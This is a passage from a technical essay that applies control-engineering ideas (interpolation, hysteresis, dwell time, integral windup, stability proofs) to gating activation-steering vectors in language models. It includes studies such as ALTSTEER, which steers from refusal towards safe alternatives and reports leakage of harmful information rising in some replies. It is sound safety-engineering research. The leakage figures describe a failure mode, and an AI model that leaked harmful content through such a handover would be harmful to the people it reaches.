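Each correction is stable alone because it doesn't change the score it responds to. K₁ adds warmth in response to caution, and the added warmth then fades. When both corrections run, caution adds warmth and warmth adds caution, creating a feedback loop that neither correction has alone. Rapid switching between the two can have the same effect.

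The blend is unstable whenever K₂'s share is between about 7% and 93%, so a designer who tested only a 5% blend near each design point would miss the instability.

Each correction has the form of a context-dependent gate on a fixed steering direction, as in CLAS. For K₁, the sensing vector w is 2e₂ and the steering direction d is e₁. The product w · d reveals hidden coupling in a single gate, but it is 0 for both K₁ and K₂. Comparing the two steering directions would not reveal the problem either, because they are perpendicular.

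The products that matter are the cross terms, w₁ · d₂ and w₂ · d₁, which show how strongly each gate reads the other's push. Both are 2 here. If each gate ignores its own direction, the eigenvalues of the sum are

0.5 ± √((w₁ · d₂) × (w₂ · d₁))

If either cross term is zero, the pair creates no new loop. Small cross terms can still compound across layers, where an activation may pass from one layer to the next unchanged instead of halving. With both cross terms at 0.1 in each of 32 layers, a small error shared between the two directions would grow about 21-fold, as in the earlier example of a single CLAS gate. A reviewer can calculate the cross terms from the learned vectors without running the model.

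### Methods from control engineering

Control engineers have long interpolated linearly between controllers, but Leith and Leithead found few theoretical results in their survey about when this works. In *LPV Controller Interpolation for Improved Gain-Scheduling Control Performance*, Wu and Kim (2002) list three common versions, which interpolate different descriptions of the controllers. They warn that each version, though intuitively appealing, can produce a controller that destabilises the plant.

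In *Stable Controller Interpolation for LPV Systems* (2008), Chang and Rasmussen blend the outputs of two controllers, each of which stabilises a simple plant on its own. The blend destabilises the plant once the first controller's share reaches 25%. One reason is that the second controller is itself unstable and depends on the plant's response to stabilise it. As its share falls, it loses influence over the plant but continues to run.

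Stilwell and Rugh proposed a method in 1998 that guarantees stability at every interpolated point. Leith and Leithead note that the method is somewhat conservative, which usually means giving up performance or rejecting designs that would have worked. The guarantee also applies only when the scheduling variable is held fixed, and Wu and Kim point out that it does not extend to fast changes. *Interpolation for gain-scheduled control with guarantees* (Bianchi and Sánchez Peña, 2011) presents a method that guarantees performance as well as stability at the intermediate points, using matrix inequalities that a computer can check.

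Chang and Rasmussen's remedy is to interpolate a parameter of the controllers instead of the controllers themselves. They start with a nominal controller that stabilises the plant. They can then write every other stabilising controller as the nominal one combined with an adjustable part, called the Youla parameter Q. Any stable Q gives a stable loop, and a weighted average of stable Qs is itself stable, so engineers can blend the Qs safely even where blending the controllers would fail.

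They tested this in a simulation of four connected water tanks, with one controller for each of two valve settings. Each controller destabilised the tanks at the other's setting. Blending the controllers' Qs kept the water levels under control while the valve settings changed rapidly. *Gain Scheduled Control Using the Dual Youla Parameterization* (Chang, 2010) later applied the approach to a real cooling system with several evaporators.

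Youla interpolation requires a linear model of the plant. Jacobians can provide a local linear model across the layers of a language model. Across tokens, the designer would have to estimate a model from test conversations, and the stability guarantee would depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

### Why the constant terms matter

A local model of a plant often has two parts: a slope, which describes how errors grow or shrink, and a constant, which determines where the plant settles. Leith and Leithead warn against dropping the constants and checking only the slopes in blended models, because a controller designed this way can make the loop unstable. The constants are especially tempting to drop when the controller has an integral term.

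The running example shows why. Without steering, the next score is 0.8 × s in context A and 0.8 × s − 0.4 in context B. The slope is 0.8 in both, so every fixed blend of the two looks stable. But suppose that drift itself turns the conversation into role-play, so that the share of B rises from 0 to 1 as the score falls from 0 to −1. In that range, the share equals −s, and the blended model is

next s = 0.8 × s − 0.4 × (−s) = 1.2 × s

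A small drift below the target now grows by 20% per token until the conversation is entirely role-play. The constant of −0.4 now affects the slope because its weight depends on the score. A designer who had dropped the constants would have calculated a slope of 0.8 and wrongly concluded that the drift would shrink.

### Implementing an interpolated controller

Two versions of a controller can behave identically while the scheduling signal is fixed and differently once it moves. Kaminer, Pascoal and colleagues (1995), in *A Velocity Algorithm for the Implementation of Gain-scheduled Controllers*, give an example with an underwater vehicle, whose drag grows with the square of its speed. At each cruising speed v, they design a controller with two terms. One is an integral term, and the other is

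push = −(β − 2v) × (departure from the cruising speed)

Here β sets the damping, which determines how quickly oscillations die away. The drag already contributes 2v of damping, so the total is β at every speed.

The obvious implementation replaces both v and the departure with the measured speed y, which gives −(β − 2y) × y. Near a cruising speed v, this term contributes damping of β − 4v instead of β − 2v, because the gain changes with the speed. The total damping therefore falls from β to β − 2v. With β = 2, the damping should be 2 at every speed, but it is 1 at a speed of 0.5 and 0 at a speed of 1, above which the loop is unstable.

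To fix this, Kaminer and colleagues multiply the gain by the rate of change of the speed and place the integrator last, just before the plant. At a constant speed, the rate of change is zero, so the varying gain contributes nothing. They prove that, for a broad class of controllers, this arrangement preserves the designed behaviour near every equilibrium. They do not establish how far from equilibrium it remains stable.

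The position of an integrator also matters in steering. Two ways to schedule the integral term are

K_I × (sum of past errors)

sum of (K_I × each past error)

Suppose the role-play has settled with an integral gain K_I of 6 and a strength of 4, and a flicker in the signal lowers K_I to 5. In the first version, the strength drops to 3.33, although nothing about the conversation has changed. In the second, it stays at 4, because the current error is zero. But the second version also carries the whole strength of 4 into the next regime, where the controller has to unwind it.

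The wind turbine case, in which a poor implementation cancelled the benefit of scheduling, involved a similar choice. Leith and Leithead's *Appropriate Realisation of Gain-Scheduled Controllers with Application to Wind Turbine Regulation* simulates a 300 kW turbine that turns its blades to limit power. Wind speed varies across the rotor, so the schedule uses the blade angle that the controller commands. In one strong, turbulent wind, the turbine's power exceeded 450 kW for 0.64% of the time with the scheduled controller, compared with 4.02% with a fixed controller.

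Leith and Leithead then moved one slow filter from before the varying gain to after it. Both versions matched the designed controllers at every equilibrium, but during gusts the second produced up to 50 kW more power, about as much as scheduling had saved. Matching at equilibrium did little to prevent this because the turbine could cross its full operating range in a second or two.

Moving the same filter past another varying part of the controller made almost no difference. Leith and Leithead therefore use rearrangement as a test. If two versions of a controller are equivalent when the scheduling signal is held constant but perform differently when it varies, the schedule's own variation is affecting the plant. A designer can run the same test on a steering schedule.

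### Averaging steering vectors

When regimes use different steering vectors, averaging them also weakens the push. If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c, their average has length

√((1 + c) / 2)

The average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 0.71 times as long as either one, and opposite vectors cancel completely. In the perpendicular case, a strength of 4 gives a total push of 2.83, with only 2 along each of the original directions. The Assistant Axis vectors for English and Swahili in Yoo and colleagues' tests had a similarity of 0.38, so their average would have 83% of the original length.

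The designer can rescale the average to length 1, which restores the size of the steering vector, but its direction may still suit neither regime. When the two original vectors are nearly opposite, that direction depends mostly on noise. Choosing one vector instead of averaging, as IDEEA does for each attention head, avoids this problem but introduces a jump at the boundary between regimes.

### Steering two behaviours at once

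A schedule may also need two corrections at full strength, for example if a conversation calls for more caution and less role-play. This case corresponds to the sum in the matrix example, not the average. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested such combinations on nine open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It paired nine target languages with 14 behaviours, such as formality, humour and refusal, for a total of 126 pairs.

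Gurgurov and colleagues used a fixed steering vector at every layer for each language and each behaviour. They compared constant strengths with CLAS gates that they trained separately and then switched on together. They also trained gates jointly, starting from the separate gates and adjusting both while both were steering the model. In a sequential version, they froze the first gate and adjusted only the second.

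The score is the harmonic mean of how well the answer meets each requirement and, for most behaviours, how relevant it is. A low score on any one part pulls a harmonic mean down strongly, so scores of 90 and 30 combine to 45.

| Method | One language or behaviour | A language and a behaviour together |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| Constant strengths | 74.8 | 49.6 |
| Separately trained gates | 84.1 | 64.8 |
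| Sequentially trained gates | | 78.3 |
| Jointly trained gates | | 82.5 |

The separate gates were the best method for a single requirement but fell behind written instructions for two. Part of their 19-point drop is probably due to the harder task, since written instructions also dropped, by 8 points.

Joint training did not remove the side effects. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with a jointly trained pair of gates and 61.2% with three gates. Constant strengths scored far lower, at 41.6% for pairs and 39.2% for three. Random guessing would score roughly 30%. The pair's loss of about 7 points may be too much for a correction that runs in ordinary conversations.

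### Instability or ordinary interference?

The separate gates might have failed together because they formed an unstable loop, as in the matrix example. A more ordinary possibility is that one push moved the activations to a region where the other vector works less well, or that the combined push was too strong.

Ordinary interference better explains most of the losses. Constant strengths don't respond to the activations, so they can't create a feedback loop through the gates, yet they had the lowest score in the table. If unstable loops had been common among the separate gates, those gates would probably have done worse than constant strengths, but they scored 15 points higher. A few of the 126 pairs could still be unstable without changing the average much.

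Cancellation between the vectors does not explain the gap between separate and joint training either. The steering directions had low cosine similarity. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues divided the length of the combined push by the sum of the individual lengths and got 0.77 for separately trained gates and 0.79 for jointly trained ones. Two perpendicular pushes would give 0.71 if they were equal in size and more if they were not, so both values are about what we would expect from directions with low cosine similarity.

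The gates changed much more. After joint training, the average product of their strengths, ignoring signs, rose from 0.08 to 0.46, so they acted more strongly at the same time. The share of positions where both strengths had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. These changes suggest coordination, but they do not show whether joint training removed a harmful loop or only adapted each gate to the activations that the other produces.

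The sequential result is equally ambiguous. Adjusting only one gate closed about three-quarters of the gap, but this could have adapted that gate to the other's effects, broken a loop between them, or both. The jointly trained gates also had extra training, without the penalty that had kept the separate gates' strengths near a constant value. Either difference may explain part of the improvement.

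The cross terms would be a good first measurement, since large ones would show where a loop is possible. The designer can then test the running model:

1. Run a prompt with both gates on, and record every strength.
2. Repeat the run on the same text, with a tiny nudge to an early activation along one of the steering directions.
3. Repeat the nudged run with the recorded strengths in place of the live gates.

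If the nudge grows much more with live gates than with recorded strengths, the gates are amplifying it through feedback. If it grows equally in both runs and the steered text is still poor, the cause is ordinary interference. Forcing the same text in both runs isolates feedback across layers. To test for feedback across tokens, the designer has to let the model write freely after the nudge and compare the gates' strengths over many runs.

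A designer can weaken a loop by reducing the cross terms or the gates' slopes, but correcting interference requires choosing new strengths with both corrections active. Joint training can help with either problem, but it needs a separate set of gates for each combination. Five regimes form ten pairs, though four are enough if a single signal orders the regimes and the controller blends only neighbours.

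## Handling changes of regime during a response

Interpolation gives the controller a correction for every reading of the scheduling signal, but the reading can change abruptly. A user can turn from a spreadsheet question to a role-play in one message, and a gate that reads every token can change the correction in the middle of a sentence. Bernhardsson and Åström include "bumpless parameter changes" in their short list of design issues for gain schedules. A badly handled change can make the steering flicker or jump, or leave the controller responding to errors from the previous regime. Text the model wrote under the old correction also stays in the conversation.

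### Flickering gates and hysteresis

Suppose that the gate in the emotional role-play (context B) can only be off, with a strength of 0, or on, with a strength of 8. It switches on whenever the alignment score s is below 0. The role-play needs a strength of 4, which this gate can supply only on average:

gate on: next s = 0.8 × s + 0.4

gate off: next s = 0.8 × s − 0.4

The score soon alternates between about 0.22 and −0.22, and the gate flips at every token. This is the limiting case of the hidden coupling in a steep sigmoid gate. The strength still averages 4, as intended. But under Taimeskhanov and colleagues' square law, a strength of 8 does four times as much harm to ordinary text as a strength of 4, so using it on half the tokens does twice as much harm as a constant 4.

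Hysteresis slows the flipping by using different thresholds for switching on and switching off:

| Switches on below | Switches off above | Tokens between flips | Score swings to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ±0.22 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | ±0.65 |
| −1 | 1 | 5 | ±1.01 |

Widening the thresholds reduces switching but increases the error. It can't stop the switching at an acceptable error, because the role-play would settle at −2 with the gate off and at 2 with it on, and both values lie outside the thresholds.

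A better "on" strength stops the gate from switching back and forth. With a strength of 4 and thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, the score in the role-play settles at 0 without reaching the upper threshold, so the gate stays on. If the user then asks about a spreadsheet (context A), the same strength pushes the score to 0.8 at the next token. The gate switches off, and it stays off after the score returns to 0.

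With hysteresis, the gate's strength depends on its previous state as well as the current score, so a score of 0 now goes with a strength of 4 in context B and 0 in context A. This partly answers the earlier objection that the alignment score cannot identify the context, but it works only if the strength roughly suits the context. In context C, the request for advice after a bereavement, steering is three times as effective as in B, so this gate would switch on and off indefinitely, with the score moving between about −0.6 and 1.2.

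A gate can also flicker because its signal is noisy. A classifier whose reading wanders between 0.45 and 0.55 will keep crossing a threshold of 0.5, even if steering has no effect on the reading. Using two thresholds, 0.4 and 0.6, would stop this flicker but delay the response to a real change. To distinguish noise from feedback caused by steering, the designer can hold the steering strength fixed and record when the gate would have flipped. Any flips that remain come from noise or the text itself rather than from feedback.

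There is no direct evidence of flicker in language models. The studies of token-level gates described earlier mostly report average toxicity, accuracy and fluency, and none tests a running model for a cycle like this one.

### Dwell time

The flicker in the role-play is at least bounded, since the score cannot leave the range from −2 to 2. With two scores, switching can make errors grow without limit even if each correction is stable alone. In the earlier example with warmth and caution, the correction K₁ adds warmth in response to caution, and K₂ adds caution in response to warmth. Alternating them at every token, starting with K₁, gives:

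| Token | 0 | 1 (K₁) | 2 (K₂) | 3 (K₁) | 4 (K₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Caution | 1 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 2.6 | 23.6 |

Each pair of tokens eventually multiplies the error by about 4.5, because the scores have no time to fade between switches.

Longer stays solve the problem. Let the size of the error be the root of the sum of the two squared scores. A stay of n tokens under either correction multiplies this size by at most

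(2n + √(4n² + 1)) / 2ⁿ

| Tokens in each stay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest factor per stay | 2.12 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 1.004 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Stays of four tokens are slightly too short, but any stay of five or more shrinks the error, whatever its initial mix of warmth and caution. This pair is therefore safe with a dwell time (the minimum stay before the controller may switch again) of five tokens.

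Liberzon's *Switching in Systems and Control* is a textbook on systems of this kind. *Stabilizing switching signals for switched systems* (2013) summarises the book's argument for slow switching, which is that a switch can add energy to the system, and the stable controllers can dissipate it if they stay active long enough. The idea predates the book. In a review of the book, Hespanha recalls that dwell time first appeared as "somewhat obscure" definitions and lemmas in early papers on supervisory control, where a high-level program chooses among several controllers.

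A strict dwell time is a drawback in a safety control because it can hold the wrong correction in place. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), warn that the state of a nonlinear system can grow to infinity before the controller is allowed to switch. A similar problem arises in a conversation when a user reveals a crisis just after the gate has switched off and the dwell time keeps it off.

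Hespanha and Morse's alternative is to limit the average rate of switching:

switches in any interval ≤ N₀ + (length of the interval) / τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, allows occasional bursts of switching. With τ = 20 tokens and N₀ = 2, a 200-token reply could contain at most 12 switches, but two could come in quick succession. Hespanha and Morse prove that, for a bounded and closed set of stable linear systems, some average dwell time is always long enough to keep switching among them stable, whatever the chatter bound. Bursts are tolerable because the error can shrink afterwards. One token under K₁ can at worst roughly double the error, but six tokens under K₂ then shrink it to 38% of that size, leaving it smaller than before.

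They also show how to get slow average switching without a timer. Each candidate controller comes with a model of the plant, and the supervisor keeps a running total of each model's squared prediction errors, in which old errors fade. Another controller takes over only if

(1 + h) × its total ≤ the active controller's total

The constant h sets the amount of hysteresis. With h = 0.5 and an active total of 0.9, a rival total of 0.5 triggers a switch but one of 0.7 does not. In the running example, with s at 0 and a strength of 4, the model for context A predicts a next score of 0.8 and the model for B predicts 0. An observed score of 0.75 would be strong evidence for A. A steering designer could fit such models from test conversations, although the guarantee would depend on how well they fit.

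A gate that reads the prompt once, like Lee and colleagues' CAST, has a built-in dwell time of one reply. This is a sensible default for most schedules because the context usually changes when a message arrives, and switching then cannot disrupt a half-written sentence.

### Stale errors and integral windup

A controller with an integral term carries a sum of past errors, and a change of regime can make that sum wrong. Take the unscheduled controller from the running example, with K = 4 and K_I = 2. When it has settled in the role-play, the score is 0 and the integral term supplies the entire strength of 4. Now the scheduling signal reports a change to context A. The controller can keep its sum or reset it to zero, and the next four scores depend on whether the report is true:

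| | The conversation has moved to A | The report is false and it is still in B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sum | 0.80, 0.48, 0.29, 0.17 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Reset the sum | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.40, −0.48, −0.42, −0.31 |

Resetting the sum is right only when the regime has really changed. A new user message is fairly good evidence of a change, unlike a brief fluctuation in the signal halfway through a reply. The designer can also preset the sum so that the controller starts from a stored strength for the new regime, such as 4 on entering the role-play.

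Bumpless transfer does the opposite of a reset. It sets the incoming controller's sum so that the strength is the same just before and just after the switch:

new sum = (old strength + new K × s) / new K_I

If K_I falls from 6 to 3 while the strength is 4 and the score is 0, the sum has to rise from 0.67 to 1.33 to keep the strength at 4. Hespanha and Morse avoid this calculation in their supervisor by placing one shared integrator after all the candidate controllers, much as Kaminer and colleagues place their integrator last. Both methods carry over the old strength, which suits a change of controller within the same context better than a change of context.

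Integral windup, the build-up of errors that the controller cannot correct, is a more severe version of the stale sum. Suppose the designer caps the strength at 3. The role-play needs 4, so its score settles at −0.5 and the sum grows by 0.5 at every token. After 100 tokens the sum is about 50, and the formula gives a strength of about 100. If the user then returns to the spreadsheet, the strength stays at the cap for about 19 more tokens while the sum shrinks, and the score climbs to nearly 3.

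The standard remedy is to recalculate the sum whenever the cap applies, so that the formula gives exactly the capped strength. Here, recalculating holds the sum at 0.5, and the score in A never rises above 0.2. The leaky integral in Eshraghi and colleagues' CLABS also limits windup, because the integral cannot exceed the largest error.

Integrators have caused trouble in aircraft when the operating mode changed. The National Academies' *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* describes a test landing of the Boeing 777 in July 1994. The automatic speedbrakes pitched the nose down after touchdown, and the pilot's corrections grew into an oscillation. Tests pointed to an integrator in the elevator controls as the main contributor. Boeing's engineers changed how the integrator handled large reversals of the control column, and cut its gain from 8 to 3 at touchdown. Windup in a steered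 language model has so far been predicted from control theory but not observed in the steering experiments described here.

### Rate limits and the YF-22 accident

A rate limit smooths a switch by restricting how much the strength can change per token, but this delays the full change. With a limit of 1 per token, a conversation that enters the role-play with the score s at 0 drifts to −0.45 before the strength has adjusted. On the way back to the spreadsheet, s rises to 0.90. An immediate change in strength would have kept s at 0 in both cases. Whether a gradual change makes the text read better is an open question, since a sudden change in strength need not produce a noticeable break in style.

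The delay is more dangerous inside a feedback loop, because the controller keeps reacting to errors that its earlier commands have not had time to correct. In a JAS 39 fighter accident at a public display in Stockholm, limits on how fast the control surfaces could move raised the effective delay between the stick and the aircraft's pitch response from under 100 milliseconds to around 800. In a steering schedule, the rate limit therefore belongs on the base strength for the regime, not on the feedback term.

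A change of gain and a rate limit both contributed to the crash of a YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, on 25 April 1992. According to the National Academies, the aircraft was making low passes over Edwards Air Force Base. On the second pass, the pilot raised the landing gear at the start of the climb, and the nose began to swing up and down at about 40 feet. After four or five swings, the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot escaped safely, but the aircraft was destroyed.

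Raising the landing gear automatically changed the pitch command gradients, which set how strongly the aircraft responds to the stick. Thrust vectoring, which swivels the engine nozzles, was on, although the test procedures required it to be off at low altitude. The new gradients were meant for quick recoveries at high altitude and were far too large for a slow aircraft near the ground. Small stick movements drove the tail surfaces to their maximum speed, which added delay. The pilot, who was part of the feedback loop, at first believed that the aircraft had failed, although nothing had broken.

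A steering schedule could fail in a similar way by applying the role-play gain of 12 in a spreadsheet conversation, where that gain is unstable. An intermittent fault in the scheduling signal would be enough to cause this.

Logic for smoothing the transition may also have contributed. *F-22 Prang at NAS Fallon, Nevada* (2018), a thread on a pilots' forum, reproduces a 1992 Aviation Week article about the Air Force investigation. According to the article, the software added a temporary bias when the gear lever moved, to stop the tail surfaces from twitching. The stick was fully forward at that instant, so the bias was strongly nose-up. The pilot released the stick 0.2 seconds later, but the bias took four seconds to fade and pitched the nose up unexpectedly. This evidence is second-hand, but it illustrates a weakness of bumpless transfer. An adjustment that is right at the moment of the switch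 can be wrong immediately afterwards.

### What remains after steering stops

Resetting the controller leaves the text already generated in the model's context, where it still influences the rest of the reply. For example, if a steered model has written that it will play a character, that statement still affects the reply after the steering vector is removed.

Earlier steering also persists in the cache. To avoid recomputing the whole text at every token, a transformer stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token at each layer, and self-attention reads them when processing new tokens. If the controller steers at layer 13, the stored vectors in later layers reflect that steering. Switching the gate off stops the steering of new tokens but leaves the stored vectors unchanged, so they can still influence the rest of the response.

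The designer can remove the cached effects by discarding the cache and running the unsteered model over the existing text. Comparing the next scores with and without this step shows how much the cache matters. To remove the effects in the text, the designer has to delete some of it. Eshraghi and colleagues describe an existing method, FASB, that tracks the model's internal states and, when it determines that steering is necessary, backtracks and regenerates the offending tokens. Replacing tokens the user has already seen is awkward, so a designer who relies on backtracking has to delay showing the text.

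A short settling time in the score can be a misleading guide for the schedule, because a sentence that commits the model to a role can change b, the pull of the context, for the rest of the reply. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depends mostly on the latest user message, which suggests that such effects weaken between turns.

### ALTSTEER: from refusal to a safe alternative

Some schedules deliberately change regime during a reply. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) starts by steering towards refusal and gradually shifts to steering towards a helpful alternative. The aim is to replace bare refusals such as "I can't answer that" with replies that explain the problem and offer something safe.

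The method uses two vectors. The refusal vector is the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refuses, minus the average for harmful prompts that it answers. The alternative vector is the difference between explained refusals and one-sentence refusals of the same prompts, after removing the part that lies along the refusal vector. A gate reads the prompt once. It measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal vector at every layer, and switches steering on if the average is positive. The strengths at token i then follow

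refusal strength = r₀ × (1 − √(i / T))

alternative strength = a₀ × (1 + √(i / T))

T is the maximum length, 512 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering acts at layer 13, and the two strengths start at r₀ = 1.5 and a₀ = 1. They reach 0.75 and 1.5 at token 128, and 0 and 2 at token 512. Because of the square root, they change fastest in the first few tokens.

Kwon and colleagues compared this staged schedule with four others on two sets of 100 harmful prompts. They disabled the gate so that steering applied to every prompt. The table shows the share of replies that contained both a refusal and an alternative.

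| Schedule | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Staged (ALTSTEER) | 96% | 80% |
| Response-aware: shifts once the activation aligns with refusal | 97% | 83% |
| Constant: both vectors at their average strengths | 83% | 53% |
| Reverse: from alternative towards refusal | 79% | 72% |
| Hard switch: refusal only for one sentence, then alternative only | 11% | 12% |

The hard switch did far worse than the constant schedule, which has no transition, but the abruptness of the change is probably not the main cause. The hard switch also differs in leaving the alternative vector out of the first sentence. The model still refused 97% and 92% of the prompts, so the refusal vector probably produced a short, complete refusal that left little for the second correction to continue. On this reading, the problem was that the earlier text persisted, not that the loop was unstable. A hard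 change in strengths with both vectors active from the start would separate the two explanations.

The response-aware schedule uses feedback, because it reads the model's state at every token. Its advantage over the staged schedule is only one to three prompts in a hundred, which is too small to show that the feedback helped.

Kwon and colleagues also tracked the activation at layer 13 just before each steering step. Its cosine similarity with the refusal vector began at about 0.08 to 0.10, crossed zero around token 25 and settled near −0.05. The measurement excludes the current steering step, so they interpret the decline as an effect of earlier steering on later generation, though not as causal proof. Steering acts only at this layer, and the cached vectors that feed into the measurement come from unsteered activations, so earlier steering could have affected the measurement only through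 the generated text. The same drop might occur in any reply that moves from a refusal to an explanation.

The handover has a safety drawback. Across four sets of harmful prompts, the share of Llama's replies that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, but the share of those replies that also leaked harmful information rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Replies that did both therefore rose from about 2% to about 13% of all replies. Safe alternatives rose much more, from 22.4% to 61.1%, so the method may still be worthwhile where a bare refusal has serious drawbacks. On Qwen 2.5 7B, which already offered alternatives 90% of the time, the method slightly lowered the share of safe ones, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

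Tests of each vector alone suggest that the alternative vector causes most of the leakage. The leakage rate was 5.5% with the refusal vector alone, 24.9% with the alternative vector alone and 18.0% with both. A designer could therefore let the refusal strength fade to a nonzero floor and test whether this reduces leakage without bringing back bare refusals.

### Switching on at once and off slowly

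Switching steering on late rarely carries the same risk as switching it off late. If the controller waits five tokens before steering the role-play, the score falls to −1.34, and the model may write something that persists. If it keeps steering a spreadsheet answer for five tokens too long, the score reaches 2.69. The second error is larger on the scale, but its likely result is a slightly odd sentence. When a missed intervention is more harmful or harder to undo than an unnecessary one, the controller should switch steering on immediately and off slowly.

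The schedule should switch to the safer correction at once, without any delay from a rate limit or dwell time. It should switch that correction off slowly, waiting until the signal has been clear for some time and then reducing the strength gradually. If the strength falls by 20% per token after a return to the spreadsheet, the score peaks at about 1.6 before it fades. The designer has to check that context A can tolerate this.

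Separate on and off thresholds can produce the same asymmetry from one message to the next. In Kwon and colleagues' tests on Llama, a gate threshold of 0 caught 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts that triggered it were harmful. A threshold of −0.1 caught 96.7% of harmful prompts, but only 64.7% of the prompts that triggered it were harmful. A schedule could turn steering on when the score rises above 0 and off only when it falls below −0.1. Messages scoring between the two thresholds would then be steered only if steering was already on. The signal seems stable enough for this, because the gate still fired on 89.5% of harmful requests when a harmless exchange on the same topic came first, compared with 93.0% without that exchange.

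When steering switches off slowly, each false alarm causes more unneeded steering. Suppose a token-level detector gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless tokens, independently, and one alarm keeps steering on for the rest of the reply. About 87% of harmless 200-token replies would receive some steering. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut this to about 2% but delay steering by one token. Real false alarms tend to cluster on neighbouring tokens, so the improvement would be smaller.

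A false alarm can also do serious harm. When Kwon and colleagues calibrated CAST's gate on general prompts, it fired on many maths questions, and the whole reply was steered. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. A correction this disruptive needs a stricter trigger or a weaker first stage, such as starting at low strength and increasing it only if the alarm persists.

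Sometimes neither regime is a safer default. If one correction discourages emotional language in a role-play and another encourages warmth towards a bereaved user, holding either for too long harms the user in the other context. The controller should then use a correction that is acceptable in both contexts until the signal is clear.

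## What can be proved about stability

A proof could show that a schedule is stable in every conversation, at least for a given model of the plant, which simulating a few conversations can't do. The easiest proofs use frozen analysis, which checks the loop at one fixed value of the scheduling signal at a time. But a loop that is stable at every fixed value can become unstable when the signal changes.

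### Stable at every setting, unstable in use

Bernhardsson and Åström present a counterexample that they credit to Shamma and Athans. The plant is a resonator, like a weight on a spring, and the scheduling variable θ changes the stiffness of the spring:

acceleration + 0.2 × velocity + (1 + 0.5θ) × position = push

Engineers write this plant as 1/(s² + 0.2s + 1 + 0.5θ), where s stands for taking a rate of change, not for the alignment score. Since θ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the stiffness ranges from 0.5 to 1.5.

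The schedule has a controller for every value of θ. While θ is fixed, the loop responds well to a new target, and in the same way for every θ. But when θ varies over time as θ = cos 2t, the position swings more and more widely.

A child pumps a playground swing in a similar way, by rising and sinking twice in each full swing. The resonator's natural frequency is about 1 radian per second, so cos 2t also goes through two cycles per oscillation. By a standard approximation, this pumping makes the oscillations grow by 12.5% per second while friction shrinks them by 10%, a net growth of about 2.5%. The controller doesn't prevent this growth because it cancels the plant's resonance instead of damping it. Cancellation is harmless at a fixed θ, since the resonance then dies away by itself.

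Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, explain in general why a system that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable when the setting varies. A stable system can amplify an error for a while before shrinking it. If the system keeps changing so that the error is always in an amplifying phase, the error never shrinks. Frozen analysis misses this because it only checks that the error eventually shrinks at each fixed setting. The alternating corrections for warmth and caution failed for the same reason. Conversely, some systems are unstable at every fixed setting but stable when the setting varies.

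Amplification of this kind needs at least two interacting quantities, such as two scores, or a score and an integral term. With one score and a proportional rule, a stable loop multiplies the error at every token by a number between −1 and 1, so the error shrinks. An external signal therefore can't destabilise the loop by switching between stable gains, although a signal that depends on the score still can, through hidden coupling.

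### How slow is slow enough?

The usual way to rule out this instability is to require the scheduling signal to change slowly. A simple argument shows how slowly, using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of the error. Suppose each of two regimes has its own measure of two scores, x and y:

V₁ = x² + 4y²

V₂ = 4x² + y²

While a regime is active, the error's energy by that regime's measure falls to a fraction ρ of its previous value at every token. When the regime changes, the designer has to switch measures, and the same error may have more energy by the new one. The error (1, 0) has an energy of 1 by V₁ and 4 by V₂. Switching between V₁ and V₂ in either direction multiplies an error's energy by at most 4, so μ, the largest possible factor of increase, is 4.

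A stay of N tokens followed by a change of regime therefore multiplies the energy by at most μ × ρᴺ. If this is below 1, the error shrinks over every such cycle. With μ = 4 and ρ = 0.8, the bound is 1.05 for six tokens and 0.84 for seven, so the guarantee requires each stay to last at least seven tokens.

The argument is conservative because it assumes the error points in the worst direction at every change. Still, a gate that reads its signal once per message easily meets its condition if replies are typically 200 tokens long.

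Shamma and Athans prove a similar result for gradual changes. They assume that, at every fixed setting, an error shrinks at least as fast as

size after time t ≤ m × e^(−λt) × initial size

Here m is the largest temporary amplification and λ is the rate of decay. The system remains stable if the matrix that describes it changes more slowly than

λ² / (4 × m × ln m)

With λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.045 per unit of time for m = 2 and 0.011 for m = 4. If m is 1, nothing is amplified and the system may change at any speed. The proof divides time into intervals long enough for the decay to undo the amplification, and treats the change within each interval as a small disturbance.

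This test is even more conservative. For the resonator without its controller, it guarantees stability only if θ oscillates at less than about 0.01 radians per second. According to the swing approximation, the resonator is unstable only when θ oscillates at between roughly 1.85 and 2.15 radians per second. The test therefore excludes almost all of the stable frequencies along with the unstable ones.

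Shamma and Athans (1991), in *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants*, extend the result to robustness and performance, even if the plant contains delays or other dynamics missing from the model. According to Leith and Leithead, however, more robustness requires slower variation, and a schedule keeps the full robustness of its fixed designs only as the rate of change approaches zero.

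These results assume an external signal, but many steering gates depend on activations that the steering itself changes. In *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems*, Shamma and Athans (1988) analyse scheduling on a nonlinear plant's own output, and prove stability only for small departures and inputs. Leith and Leithead object that these conditions generally confine the output to a small region, whereas a schedule has to cover a wide range of operating points.

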